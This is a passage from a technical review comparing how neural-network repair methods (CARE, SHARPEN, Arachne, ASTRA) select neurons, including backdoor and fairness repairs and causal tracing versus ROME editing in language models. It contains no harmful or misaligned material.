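A learned mask replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to ablate each neuron with a number m between 0 and 1. The neuron's activation becomes m·h + (1 − m)·b, where h is its original activation and b is the ablation value. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values at once to reduce the failure, the damage to correct behaviour and the number of altered neurons. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

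The simple networks show two difficulties with masks. If b = 0 and both values of m start at 1, the gradient of the OR network's failure score is zero, so gradient descent cannot change the mask. Different starting values can help. In the AND network, gradient descent lowers both values equally until they reach 0.5, which removes the failure but does not show which neuron to choose. A penalty on intermediate values can help with this.

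The table compares the computation needed for one batch of failing inputs on CARE's census network, where CARE selected 13 of the 139 neurons. It leaves out the initial run of the intact network, and measuring the damage to correct behaviour requires further inputs.

| Method | Passes | Census network |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | n | 139 |
| Backward sweep | n | 139 |
| Greedy selection | k·n − k(k − 1)/2 | 1,729 |
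| Single neurons and all pairs | n(n + 1)/2 | 9,730 |
| All sets of k neurons | n!/(k!(n − k)!) | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sampled Shapley values, r orders | up to r·n | 6,950 for r = 50 |
| Random groups | one per group | about 335 to 3,000, at the ratios of groups to components that COAR used |
| Deep SHAP | one forward and one backward per layer, model and reference input | 10 of each, for five layers, two models and one reference |
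| Learned mask, T steps | T forward and T backward | 1,000 of each for T = 1,000 |

An engineer can also shortlist neurons with a fast method, then calculate exact scores within the shortlist. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for input features, choosing those with high individual scores and calculating the interactions among them exactly. For 13 shortlisted neurons, measuring every subset takes 2¹³ = 8,192 passes. From these measurements, the engineer can calculate all the Shapley values and interaction indices within the shortlist, with the other neurons left intact, and find the smallest set whose ablation removes the failure on the tested inputs. The shortlist should come from a method that can detect redundant neurons, since single ablations would leave out both members of an OR pair.

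## Tests of whether causal selection produces better repairs

To test whether a method ranks neurons well, an experimenter has to repeat the repair with neurons chosen differently and compare the results. A successful repair alone does not show this, because the search for new weights might have succeeded with other neurons too.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes only the selection rule. Every rule is applied to the same network with the same inputs, and scores neurons for their influence on the same outcome. The search algorithm and the number of candidate networks it may try also stay the same. Each rule selects the same number of neurons from the same layers, and the experimenter reports how many weights the search can change, since this varies between neurons. In a standard VGG16, a widely used image classifier, a neuron in the first dense layer has 25,088 incoming weights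 and one in the second has 4,096.

Two rules for selecting neurons can look equally good if the repair is allowed to change many neurons. If one neuron causes a failure and 12 harmless neurons always have the same activation, a suspiciousness score ranks all 13 equally. A repair that can change 13 neurons will then always include the cause. A repair that can change only three, with ties broken at random, will include it 23% of the time (3 in 13). The test should therefore compare the rules at several limits on the number of neurons changed.

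Running the search on randomly chosen neurons shows how well it performs without any ranking. One random set is not enough, since it may contain an important neuron by luck. A worthless ranking would still beat all of five random sets one time in six, but using 19 sets reduces that chance to one in 20. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), a comparison of repair tools, similarly includes random search as a baseline.

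The experimenter also needs held-out failures that neither the ranking nor the search has used. Otherwise, a selection rule may seem better only because the weights it picks make the repair data easier to memorise. The comparison must also account for damage to the network, because a search that is allowed to ruin it can remove almost any failure.

### CARE's comparison of four selection rules

Bing Sun and colleagues ran CARE's particle swarm on neurons selected by causal score, by gradient and at random, and then on all the network's weights. The first three rules selected equally many neurons, and all used the same α, the constant that sets the importance of accuracy. The search over all weights had only as much time as CARE's own search. Averaging the individual results for each task gives:

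| Task | Measure | Causal | Gradient | Random | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (6 repairs) | Improvement | 61.9% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| | Accuracy lost (points) | 1.5 | 17.8 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| Backdoor (3 repairs) | Improvement | 99.5% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 36.2% |
| | Accuracy lost (points) | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Safety (3 repairs) | Improvement | 99.8% | 35.7% | 24.4% | 74.2% |
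| | Correct behaviour lost (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Some averages in the paper's text do not match its table. For safety, the text gives 36.6% for random neurons and 55.6% for all weights. It also gives a gradient result above 90% for property φ7, but the table has 14.5%. The researchers mention fixing a bug that affected the φ7 network, so they probably updated the table but not all of the text. The text's overall average for random neurons is 47.6% instead of 44.5% because it uses the outdated safety figure.

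In the backdoor and safety tests, causal selection beat random and gradient selection on all six networks. If causal and random selection were equally good, causal selection would win on all six only one time in 64. Searching all the weights also beat random selection on all six, even though that search had far more weights to adjust. This suggests that the random sets usually lacked neurons that the repair needed.

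In the backdoor tests, the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between causal and random selection. CARE considered only dense layers in the image classifiers, and the paper does not specify whether the random neurons came from the same layers. If they came from the whole network, the test also measured the benefit of choosing dense layers, which requires no causal analysis. This objection does not apply to the safety networks, because they have only dense layers.

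### Why random neurons did well on fairness

Repairing random neurons reduced the fairness gap more than repairing causally selected ones in four of the six repairs, but it lowered accuracy much more. A network can close the gap between groups by giving everyone the same prediction. About 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted a low income for everyone would be 76% accurate and have no gap. After the three census repairs with random neurons, accuracy was 74%, 78% and 77%. Bing Sun and colleagues do not report how many favourable predictions the repaired networks made, but these figures suggest that the networks had lost most of their ability to distinguish higher earners from lower earners.

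Some of the searches also seem to have failed by their own standard. In the census gender repair, a one-point loss of accuracy was worthwhile only if undesired behaviour fell by more than four points. With gradient-selected neurons, accuracy fell by 14.2 points, so the share of people whose prediction changed with their gender would have had to fall by 57 points to offset the loss. The swarm more likely returned a network that scored worse than the original on the measure it was optimising.

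CARE normally rejects repairs that lose more than 3 points of accuracy. This check would have rejected all six random repairs and five of the six gradient repairs. (CARE's own repair for census race lost 3.2 points, though rounding may account for the excess.) The remaining gradient repair, on the bank marketing network, can be compared with CARE's at a similar loss of accuracy. Causal selection did slightly better on this network, reducing the gap by 94.9% and losing 1.3 points of accuracy, while gradient selection reduced the gap by 93.0% and lost 2.3 points.

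The researchers also tuned α only for CARE. Random or gradient selection might have lost less accuracy with a higher α. A better test would vary α for every selection rule and compare the improvements at equal accuracy.

The gradient rule had another disadvantage on fairness. It ranked neurons by their influence on the score for the favourable class, while CARE ranked them by their effect on the difference in that score between two records that differ only in the protected feature. A neuron that raises both records' scores equally has a large gradient but contributes nothing to the difference. The two methods therefore differed both in how they measured a neuron's influence and in which outcome they measured it on.

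Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *FairFLRep* that the choice of outcome matters. Their repair method adapts localization to fairness, and they use separate data for repair and testing. When they varied the method's two stages, they found that considering fairness was important in both localization and modification. A gradient rule aimed at the difference between paired records might therefore have done better than the one in CARE's test.

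### SHARPEN's random and bottom-ranked neurons

Xinyu Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN's ranking by giving its search algorithm, CMA-ES, equally many top-ranked, random or bottom-ranked neurons. They used three tasks: a backdoor in the image classifier VGG13, an adversarial attack on VGG13, and racial unfairness in a census network. The table gives the percentage change in each failure, with the change in accuracy in brackets:

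| Task | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | −99.12% (−0.60%) | −0.51% (−1.53%) | −0.05% (−0.14%) |
| Adversarial attack | −95.00% (−0.66%) | −0.48% (−0.66%) | −0.66% (−0.06%) |
| Unfairness | −90.80% (−2.37%) | −36.36% (−1.54%) | −16.67% (−3.05%) |

SHARPEN's search weights accuracy heavily, and repairing random neurons reduced unfairness by only 36%, while accuracy fell by 1.5%. In CARE's test on census race, repairing random neurons reduced unfairness by 99.5%, but accuracy fell by 14 points. The experiments differ in several ways, including how they measure unfairness, but together they suggest that random selection looks effective mainly when the search can sacrifice accuracy.

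Random neurons probably also did better on the census task because the network is small. Suppose a failure depends on five neurons. A random set of 13 neurons from a network of 139 has a 39% chance of including at least one of the five. For 20 neurons out of 3,000, the chance is 3%. In a large network, almost any informative ranking will beat random selection, so comparing against random selection cannot show whether one informative ranking is better than another.

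SHARPEN's ranking for backdoors also relies on a clean copy of the network, which the random control does not use. An engineer with the same copy could rank neurons by how much their weights or activations had changed. The experiment shows that SHARPEN's ranking finds useful neurons, but without this simpler ranking as a control, it does not show that Shapley values are the reason.

### SHARPEN's re-runs of CARE

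Xinyu Sun and colleagues also ran CARE on three larger networks with backdoors. Besides BadNets, they used two other attacks: Blend, which adds a faint watermark to the image, and WaNet, which distorts it. They repaired each network using 1,000 test images and measured the attack success rate on the remaining ones. Averaged over the three attacks, the results were:

| Network | Method | Attack success | Accuracy | Ranking time | Search time |
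|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | CARE | −97.9% | −5.8% | 43 s | 466 s |
| VGG13 | SHARPEN | −98.7% | −1.0% | 8 s | 24 s |
| ResNet18 | CARE | −94.4% | −4.3% | 46 s | 543 s |
| ResNet18 | SHARPEN | −100.0% | +4.7% | 4 s | 24 s |
| VGG16 | CARE | −0.8% | −2.2% | 34,324 s | 5,543 s |
| VGG16 | SHARPEN | −91.9% | −5.3% | 12 s | 169 s |

CARE removed nearly all of the backdoor behaviour from VGG13 and ResNet18 but reduced accuracy more than SHARPEN did. On VGG16, CARE took nine and a half hours to rank neurons but changed the attack success rate by less than 2% for every attack. SHARPEN removed the BadNets backdoor from VGG16 but reduced the network's accuracy by 11.3%.

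SHARPEN's gain in accuracy on ResNet18 needs an explanation other than good localization. The network's accuracy was 99.0% without a backdoor but 86% to 88% after the attacks, so a repair had an unusual amount of lost accuracy to recover.

CARE's failure on VGG16 may come from its search rather than its ranking. In a standard VGG16, a tenth of the neurons in the first dense layer have about 10 million incoming weights in total, and CARE's swarm makes only about 2,000 attempts to find good values for them. The repair could therefore have failed even with a perfect causal ranking. VGG13 processed much smaller images, for which the first dense layer usually has 49 times fewer weights per neuron. SHARPEN avoids much of this problem by selecting fewer neurons and, in convolutional layers, individual weights.

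The BadNets result on VGG16 supports this explanation. CARE left the attack success rate unchanged and reduced accuracy by 2.7%, so the original weights would have scored better. A search that keeps its best candidate should have returned the original network, unless the test images gave different results from the repair images.

Running each search algorithm on each method's neurons could separate the effect of neuron selection from the effect of the search. If CARE's neurons worked with CMA-ES, the problem would be the swarm search. If SHARPEN's neurons failed with the swarm search, that would also suggest the search was the problem. Xinyu Sun and colleagues tried neither combination. SHARPEN's neurons also worked with RACOS, however, so their usefulness does not depend on one search algorithm, at least in small fairness networks.

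In *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that other repair methods improved when they used the neurons selected by INNER, the paper's own method. INNER uses a model probe to score how much each neuron contributes to a failure. Probes are normally small classifiers trained on activations, so they measure what a neuron's activity can predict, not what happens when that activity is changed. The result shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it is not evidence that causal selection works better than correlational selection.

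SHARPEN also includes INNER in its comparison and reports that INNER's BadNets repair changed accuracy on ResNet18 by +19.9%. That is impossible, because it would raise accuracy from 86.9% to 104%. At least one of the re-runs therefore contains an error, which is another reason to be cautious about a single surprising result such as CARE's failure on VGG16.

### Arachne's test on ordinary errors

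*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, a method for repairing ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate backdoors. It selects individual weights instead of neurons, using two measures. One is the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weight. The other, called forward impact, is the weight multiplied by the activation it carries. Setting the weight to zero would reduce the next neuron's input by this amount, so forward impact measures the effect of an intervention one step downstream. Arachne selects the weights that no other weight exceeds on both measures.

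In the first experiments, Arachne used a particle swarm to correct one misclassified image at a time. On traffic signs it succeeded in 19 of 30 runs, compared with 10 when Sohn and colleagues selected weights by gradient alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it succeeded in 11 runs, compared with 7 for gradient selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selecting weights at random never produced a successful repair.

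The revised paper, *Arachne* (2019), replaces the swarm with differential evolution, which creates new candidates by combining the differences between existing ones. For each of three datasets, the researchers randomly selected a tenth of a network's errors and tried to correct them by changing 8 to 14 weights. They repeated this 30 times with each selection rule:

| Dataset | Rule | Selected errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
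|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Clothing | Arachne | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Clothing | Gradient | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| Clothing | Random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | Arachne | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | Gradient | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| Traffic signs | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

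(The paper's text gives 0.31% for the correct answers that Arachne broke on CIFAR-10, but only the table's 3.1% fits the net change.)

Gradient selection corrected more errors than Arachne's rule on two datasets, but it broke more correct answers on all three. The researchers suspect that gradient selection chooses some weights with little forward impact, so the search has to change them a lot, which affects the outputs for other inputs. This suggests that combining gradients with a larger intervention helps. The benefit is substantial on CIFAR-10 and slight on the clothing images.

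Random selection had the best net result on two of the three datasets because it changed so little. It is not a good repair method, since it left nearly all the selected errors in place on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. On the clothing images, all three rules lowered overall accuracy, so leaving the network alone would have been better for overall accuracy than using any of them.

The correction rates in the table cover only the errors that the search used. The researchers also tested each repair on all of the network's errors, most of which the search had not used. Arachne's rule corrected 7.4% of them on CIFAR-10, 4.2% on the clothing images and 6.9% on traffic signs. Gradient selection corrected 11.7%, 4.7% and 6.8%, and random selection corrected 0.7%, 2.1% and 0.4%. Arachne's lead over gradient selection on traffic signs therefore shrank to 0.1 percentage points. Because the search had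 used all the images that the network already classified correctly, the comparison did not measure whether the repairs caused new errors on unseen images.

The researchers ran a separate experiment on specific kinds of error and tested the repairs on new images. For cats misclassified as dogs, Arachne corrected 83% of the errors in the repair data and 71% of those in new images. This is good evidence that its repairs generalise, but the experiment used only Arachne's own selection rule.

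### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare an interventional ranking with a suspiciousness score while keeping the search algorithm and neuron budget the same. Such a comparison would most directly test whether causal selection improves on correlational selection. CARE's comparison with a gradient baseline is not such a test, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small intervention.

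Researchers already have most of what they need for the experiment. Eniser and colleagues argued that the weights of suspicious neurons need further calibration, but they used their suspiciousness scores to generate test images, not to repair networks. *QNNRepair* (2023) uses such scores for repair and ranks neurons with seven formulas, including Ochiai. All seven rely on the association between neuron activity and failure, so comparing them cannot show whether intervention helps.

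*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes NeuRecoverLite, which selects weights that affect failing inputs but not passing ones. It then adjusts them with particle swarm optimization, which CARE also uses. An engineer could run the same search separately on the neurons from CARE's causal ranking, the neurons with the highest Ochiai scores, and the neurons containing NeuRecoverLite's weights.

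The experiment would take little computing time on a small network. CARE's search for the census gender repair took 120 seconds on a dual-core computer, so thirty searches for each of five selection rules would take about five hours. The researchers should also report how much the selected sets overlap. If the causal score and Ochiai choose nearly the same 13 neurons, similar repairs would show only that the network was a poor test case.

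*BDefects4NN* (2024) provides a larger set of networks for testing whether causal selection produces better repairs. Its database contains 1,654 networks with backdoors, made with four types of attack, four architectures and three datasets, and labels the neurons that carry each backdoor. The paper tested six localization criteria and two repair techniques and found that all had limited effectiveness, whereas the CARE and SHARPEN papers reported near-perfect backdoor repairs. This difference suggests that results on a few networks may not hold more widely.

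### Small networks, planted faults and few runs

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small networks. CARE's fairness and safety networks have about 300 neurons at most, and Arachne's clothing network has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. SHARPEN's controlled comparison includes VGG13, which is still a simple image classifier by current standards. None of these experiments tests whether causal selection helps to repair a language model, where components can compensate strongly for one another.

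Localization is easier to check with planted faults because their location is known. To test Arachne's ranking, its developers randomly chose one weight and added noise to it until at least 0.1% of the network's test answers changed. They then scored how highly each selection rule ranked the altered weight, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. On the clothing network, Arachne's rule scored 0.9945, gradient selection 0.9237 and random selection 0.4726. On traffic signs, Arachne's rule and gradient selection both scored 1.0000, so the test was too easy to distinguish them.

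Even a score of 0.9945 may not be enough for a repair. At that score, about 0.55% of the other weights ranked above the altered one on average. The clothing network has about 79,400 weights, so roughly 440 would rank above it, while Arachne's repairs of this network changed only about eight. The researchers also chose the altered weight from those with above-average gradients, which favours any rule based on gradients.

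A single altered weight is also simpler than most natural faults, which Arachne's developers acknowledge usually involve many weights, each with a smaller effect. They consider the clothing network's result encouraging because their rule had its largest advantage there, even though the altered weight had the least influence. But natural faults can also have redundant causes, and a test with one altered weight cannot show whether a rule finds them.

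Backdoors are also planted, and they may be unusually easy to localize because training links one distinctive trigger to one answer. CARE removed more than 98% of the backdoor behaviour in each network tested, while Arachne corrected 9% to 13% of a random selection of ordinary errors. Success against backdoors is weak evidence that a method can repair ordinary errors, although these two results are not directly comparable because the methods and budgets differ.

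Bing Sun and colleagues averaged five runs but did not report how much the results varied. This matters little for the gap between 99.5% and 6.4% on backdoors, but it means readers cannot tell whether the smaller difference on bank marketing, 94.9% against 93.0%, is due to chance. Xinyu Sun and colleagues gave a single figure for each set of random neurons and did not say how many sets they tried.

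Arachne's 30 runs are better, but they all repair the same trained network for each dataset. They show how much the result depends on the selected errors and the randomness of the search, but not whether it would hold for another network. Retraining the same architecture from different starting weights can spread a behaviour differently across its neurons. A stronger test would train many such networks, apply every selection rule to each one, and compare the rules within each network.

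## Whether the neurons that cause a failure are the best ones to change

An ablation shows how a failure responds when an experimenter changes a neuron's activation, but most repairs change weights. A neuron whose ablation has no effect can still be the best one for a repair to change. Take the output of the three-neuron network from the opening section, y = 2·h1 + 0·h2, and suppose that h1 is also active on some inputs for which 2 is the correct output:

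| Input | h1 | h2 | Original output | Weight on h1 set to 0 | Weight on h2 set to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing (should be 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passing (should be 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Passing (should be 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation correctly identifies h1 as the cause of the failure and h2 as irrelevant. But changing the weight on h1 breaks a correct answer, while changing the weight on h2 repairs the network without damage. So h2 is the better carrier neuron (a neuron whose weights a repair changes, whether or not it caused the failure). A suspiciousness score would have ranked h2 first, because h2 is active on every failing input and on no passing one. However, the repair will not work on new inputs that cause the same failure without activating h2.

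The general rule for a linear output is simple. Suppose a neuron has activation h on a failing input, and the repair has to lower the output by γ. The neuron's outgoing weight must then change by −γ/h, which changes the output on passing inputs by an average squared amount of

γ² × E[h² on passing inputs] / h²

The best neuron to change is therefore the one with the highest ratio of h² to E[h² on passing inputs]. Ablating a neuron changes the output by its activation times its current weight, but this ratio doesn't depend on that weight.

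### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt to base repairs on causes concerns facts in language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact to the output. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works as follows:

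1. Run the model normally, and store the activations at every layer and every token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of those numbers, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored activation at a chosen layer and token. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.
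4. Subtract the probability of "Seattle" in step 2 from its probability in step 3. The difference is the indirect effect of the restored activation.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's running total at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention layers' contributions recovered 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

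### The edit that tracing motivated

To test this conclusion, Meng and colleagues wrote new facts into a single MLP layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory that turns a key k into a value v, so that Wk = v. The key is the list of the layer's neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several preceding texts. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its general description of the subject. It then sets

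new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here k* is the subject's key, and C describes how the neurons' activations vary together on Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. The outgoing weights of neuron j change in proportion to the jth entry of C⁻¹k*. If C were diagonal, that entry would be the neuron's activation divided by its mean squared activation, so ROME also makes larger changes to the outgoing weights of neurons that are unusually active for the subject, whatever those weights are at present.

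On 7,500 false facts, the edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. When Meng and colleagues tried the edit at different layers and tokens, it generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts, but both peaks were averages over many facts.

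### Tracing effects and editing success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) already answered correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers. They scored each edit by the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

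Hase and colleagues found that edits did not generally work better at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions predicting editing success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. For many facts, tracing effects peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change these facts at layer 6.

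The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how poorly editing the last layer works, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other tested layer. Success varied so little among those layers that even a useful predictor would have had little to explain. But this lack of variation cannot fully explain why the tracing effect added so little, because on reworded prompts the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%.

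Inserting a false answer is also a different task from recovering a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants that resemble causal tracing more closely. The table uses the example of a university in Madrid, which the model should place in Spain. Each pair of figures is the share of variation explained by the choice of layer, first alone and then with the tracing effect added:

| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
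|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy run produced | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

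The relation was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added only 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added almost nothing for fact erasure, the variant most like a repair because it removes an existing answer.

Correlations with editing success were again near zero when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of adding noise. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it does not arise only because information is spread over many layers. For these facts, adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised the explained variation in editing success from 92.7% to 92.9%.

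Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override information from others. They also say that tracing identifies the right kind of component and the right token. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and whole layers, so they do not directly test rankings of individual neurons.

### Replies to the finding

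Later work offers several reasons why an edit can succeed away from the cause. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates one with a tiny network that copies its input x:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2·h2 + h3

Only h3 carries the input to the output, since h1 has no effect and h2 is always 0. If x = 1 and an experimenter patches from an input of 3, but only along the direction that moves h1 and h2 equally, the activations become (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the experimenter had patched h3. The patch produces this output by activating a path that the network never uses.

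The same paper found this effect in GPT-2 small when the model had to choose between "Mary" and "John". Patching all the activations in one MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's original preference, but patching a single direction that an optimiser had found in that layer removed 46.7% of it. An optimiser that edits weights could also exploit such unused paths, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights were responsible for the original behaviour.

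Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. They selected 16 of its 1,024 attention heads using probes trained to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output worked much better on these heads than on random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five could each be edited alone to match an edit that could use every head in the model.

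This experiment suggests that localization matters less as the modification method becomes stronger, though it does not test causal localization, because probes are correlational. The difference in method strength may help explain why random neurons failed in CARE's backdoor tests, which used a short search without gradients, while random heads succeeded with a well-trained edit.

Tracing may also find the wrong part of the causal chain. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract it for the answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching led to edits that changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. According to the paper, this makes the edits less robust because the fact remains in the model. If so, Hase and colleagues' result is evidence against one way of finding causes. Their main measure, success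 on the edited prompt, would not detect the lack of robustness.

Tracing can also identify different layers for the same fact, depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three differently worded prompts and found the strongest effect at layers 16, 12 and 20. These layers are in the same broad region, but an engineer cannot use the results to choose a single layer to edit.

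*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026), the most recent retest, used models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Two other ways of locating facts, gradients and setting MLP outputs to zero, agreed closely with causal tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. In one model, LLaDA, tracing also predicted which layers were best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

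Park and Jo compared averages across layers, as Meng and colleagues had done. A high correlation between such averages is compatible with the near-zero correlations for individual facts, because tracing may identify a region that is good to edit for most facts without showing which layer is best for a particular one. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying edits at every position on a separate set of 500 facts.

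### ASTRA and its carrier neurons

The experiments on facts concern whole layers. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines individual neurons in models that write code. These models often use outdated versions of software libraries. In one example, a new release had removed the parameter `loop` from a function, but the model kept including it. The researchers gave each repair method a description of the change and one correct program. They asked the repaired model to write the program without seeing the description, and counted a task as solved if the program passed all its tests.

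The experiments used 622 Python tasks, 708 Rust tasks and three models with 1, 8 and 9 billion parameters. The repair method, ASTRA, first finds the tokens of the correct program that the model gets wrong or gets right only narrowly. At each of these failing tokens, ASTRA aims to raise the correct token's lead, which is its score minus the score of the strongest wrong token, to 5 points.

ASTRA ranks neurons by how much they already contribute to these leads, in either direction:

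score of neuron j = the sum over failing tokens t of |k_jt × (c_t · w_j) / s_t|

Here k_jt is the neuron's activation, w_j is its list of outgoing weights, c_t is the direction in the running total that favours the correct token over the wrong one, and s_t is the divisor that rescales the total. If the activation is 2, the weights contribute 0.3 in this direction, and the divisor is 1, the neuron adds 0.6 to the lead. Setting the neuron to zero would remove this 0.6 if later layers and the divisor stayed the same. The score is therefore the size of the neuron's direct effect.

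ASTRA keeps the quarter of the layers with the highest total scores, and selects roughly 16 neurons for each token of the program. It then calculates new outgoing weights for all of them at once:

change in w_j = D_j × the sum over failing tokens u of λ_u × k_ju × d_u

The direction d_u raises the lead at token u while disturbing the scores of other tokens as little as possible. D_j is one divided by the neuron's mean squared activation on unrelated prompts, so neurons that are often active elsewhere change less. The unknowns are the strengths λ_u, which ASTRA finds by solving the linear system

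Aλ = γ, with A_tu = (c_t · d_u) / s_t × the sum over selected neurons j of D_j × k_jt × k_ju

where γ_t is the increase that the lead at token t needs. Each entry A_tu gives the effect of correcting token u on the lead at token t. Suppose two tokens each need a gain of 3 points, and each correction lowers the other token's lead by half its own strength:

λ1 − 0.5·λ2 = 3, −0.5·λ1 + λ2 = 3

The solution is λ1 = λ2 = 6. Correcting the tokens one at a time would start with λ1 = 3, which would lower the second lead by 1.5. The second correction would then need a strength of 4.5, which would undo 2.25 of the 3 points the first token had gained.

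The equations leave out the effect of the new weights on later layers, so ASTRA measures the leads again and repeats the calculation for up to ten rounds. It also fits four wordings of the prompt together, so that the repair does not depend on one phrasing.

### The gap between attribution and carriers

Gu and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring neurons are the natural place for a repair by solving the same problem with every neuron in the selected layers free to change. They called the neurons that contributed most to this solution its natural carriers. The ranks of neurons by ASTRA's score and by contribution to the solution had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.53. For the top neurons, the average overlap, which is the number on both lists divided by the number on either, was only 0.15 to 0.20. For two lists of 100 neurons, that means about 26 to 33 in common. Unrelated lists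 would have an overlap of about 0.02, so the score is informative, but the overlap did not exceed 0.29 in any of 1,332 repairs.

After one round of repair, the list of highest-scoring neurons had changed by 0.10 to 0.17 on the same scale, so roughly 5 to 9 of every 100 neurons on the list were new. The original network's ranking is therefore slightly out of date by then. ASTRA still keeps its first selection because choosing again in each round would keep adding neurons to the repair.

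The natural carriers come from ASTRA's equations, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that these carriers are not a ground truth. In those equations, a neuron's contribution depends on its activations on the failing tokens and on unrelated prompts, much like the ratio for the best carrier in a linear network. ASTRA's score also depends on the neuron's current weights, so some disagreement between the two lists follows from their definitions. For example, the neuron h2 in the opening table would be an ideal natural carrier, but its score would be zero.

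A low overlap also does not show that the highest-scoring neurons are bad ones to change. ASTRA selects exactly those neurons, and its repairs work better than those of the methods it was compared with. Many different sets of neurons can satisfy a repair's requirements, because there are far fewer requirements than adjustable weights. The researchers did not report repairs that used only the natural carriers, which would have shown whether choosing them is an improvement.

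### Three rankings with the same solver

Gu and colleagues did compare their score with two gradient-based rankings, using the same equations and the same number of neurons for each. One multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's overall error. The other used the gradient of the leads at the failing tokens, and so included effects through later layers. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on a third of each benchmark:

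| Model | Tasks | Error gradient | Lead gradient | ASTRA's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | Python | 29.8 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | Rust | 64.0 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B | Python | 25.0 | 27.9 | 61.1 |
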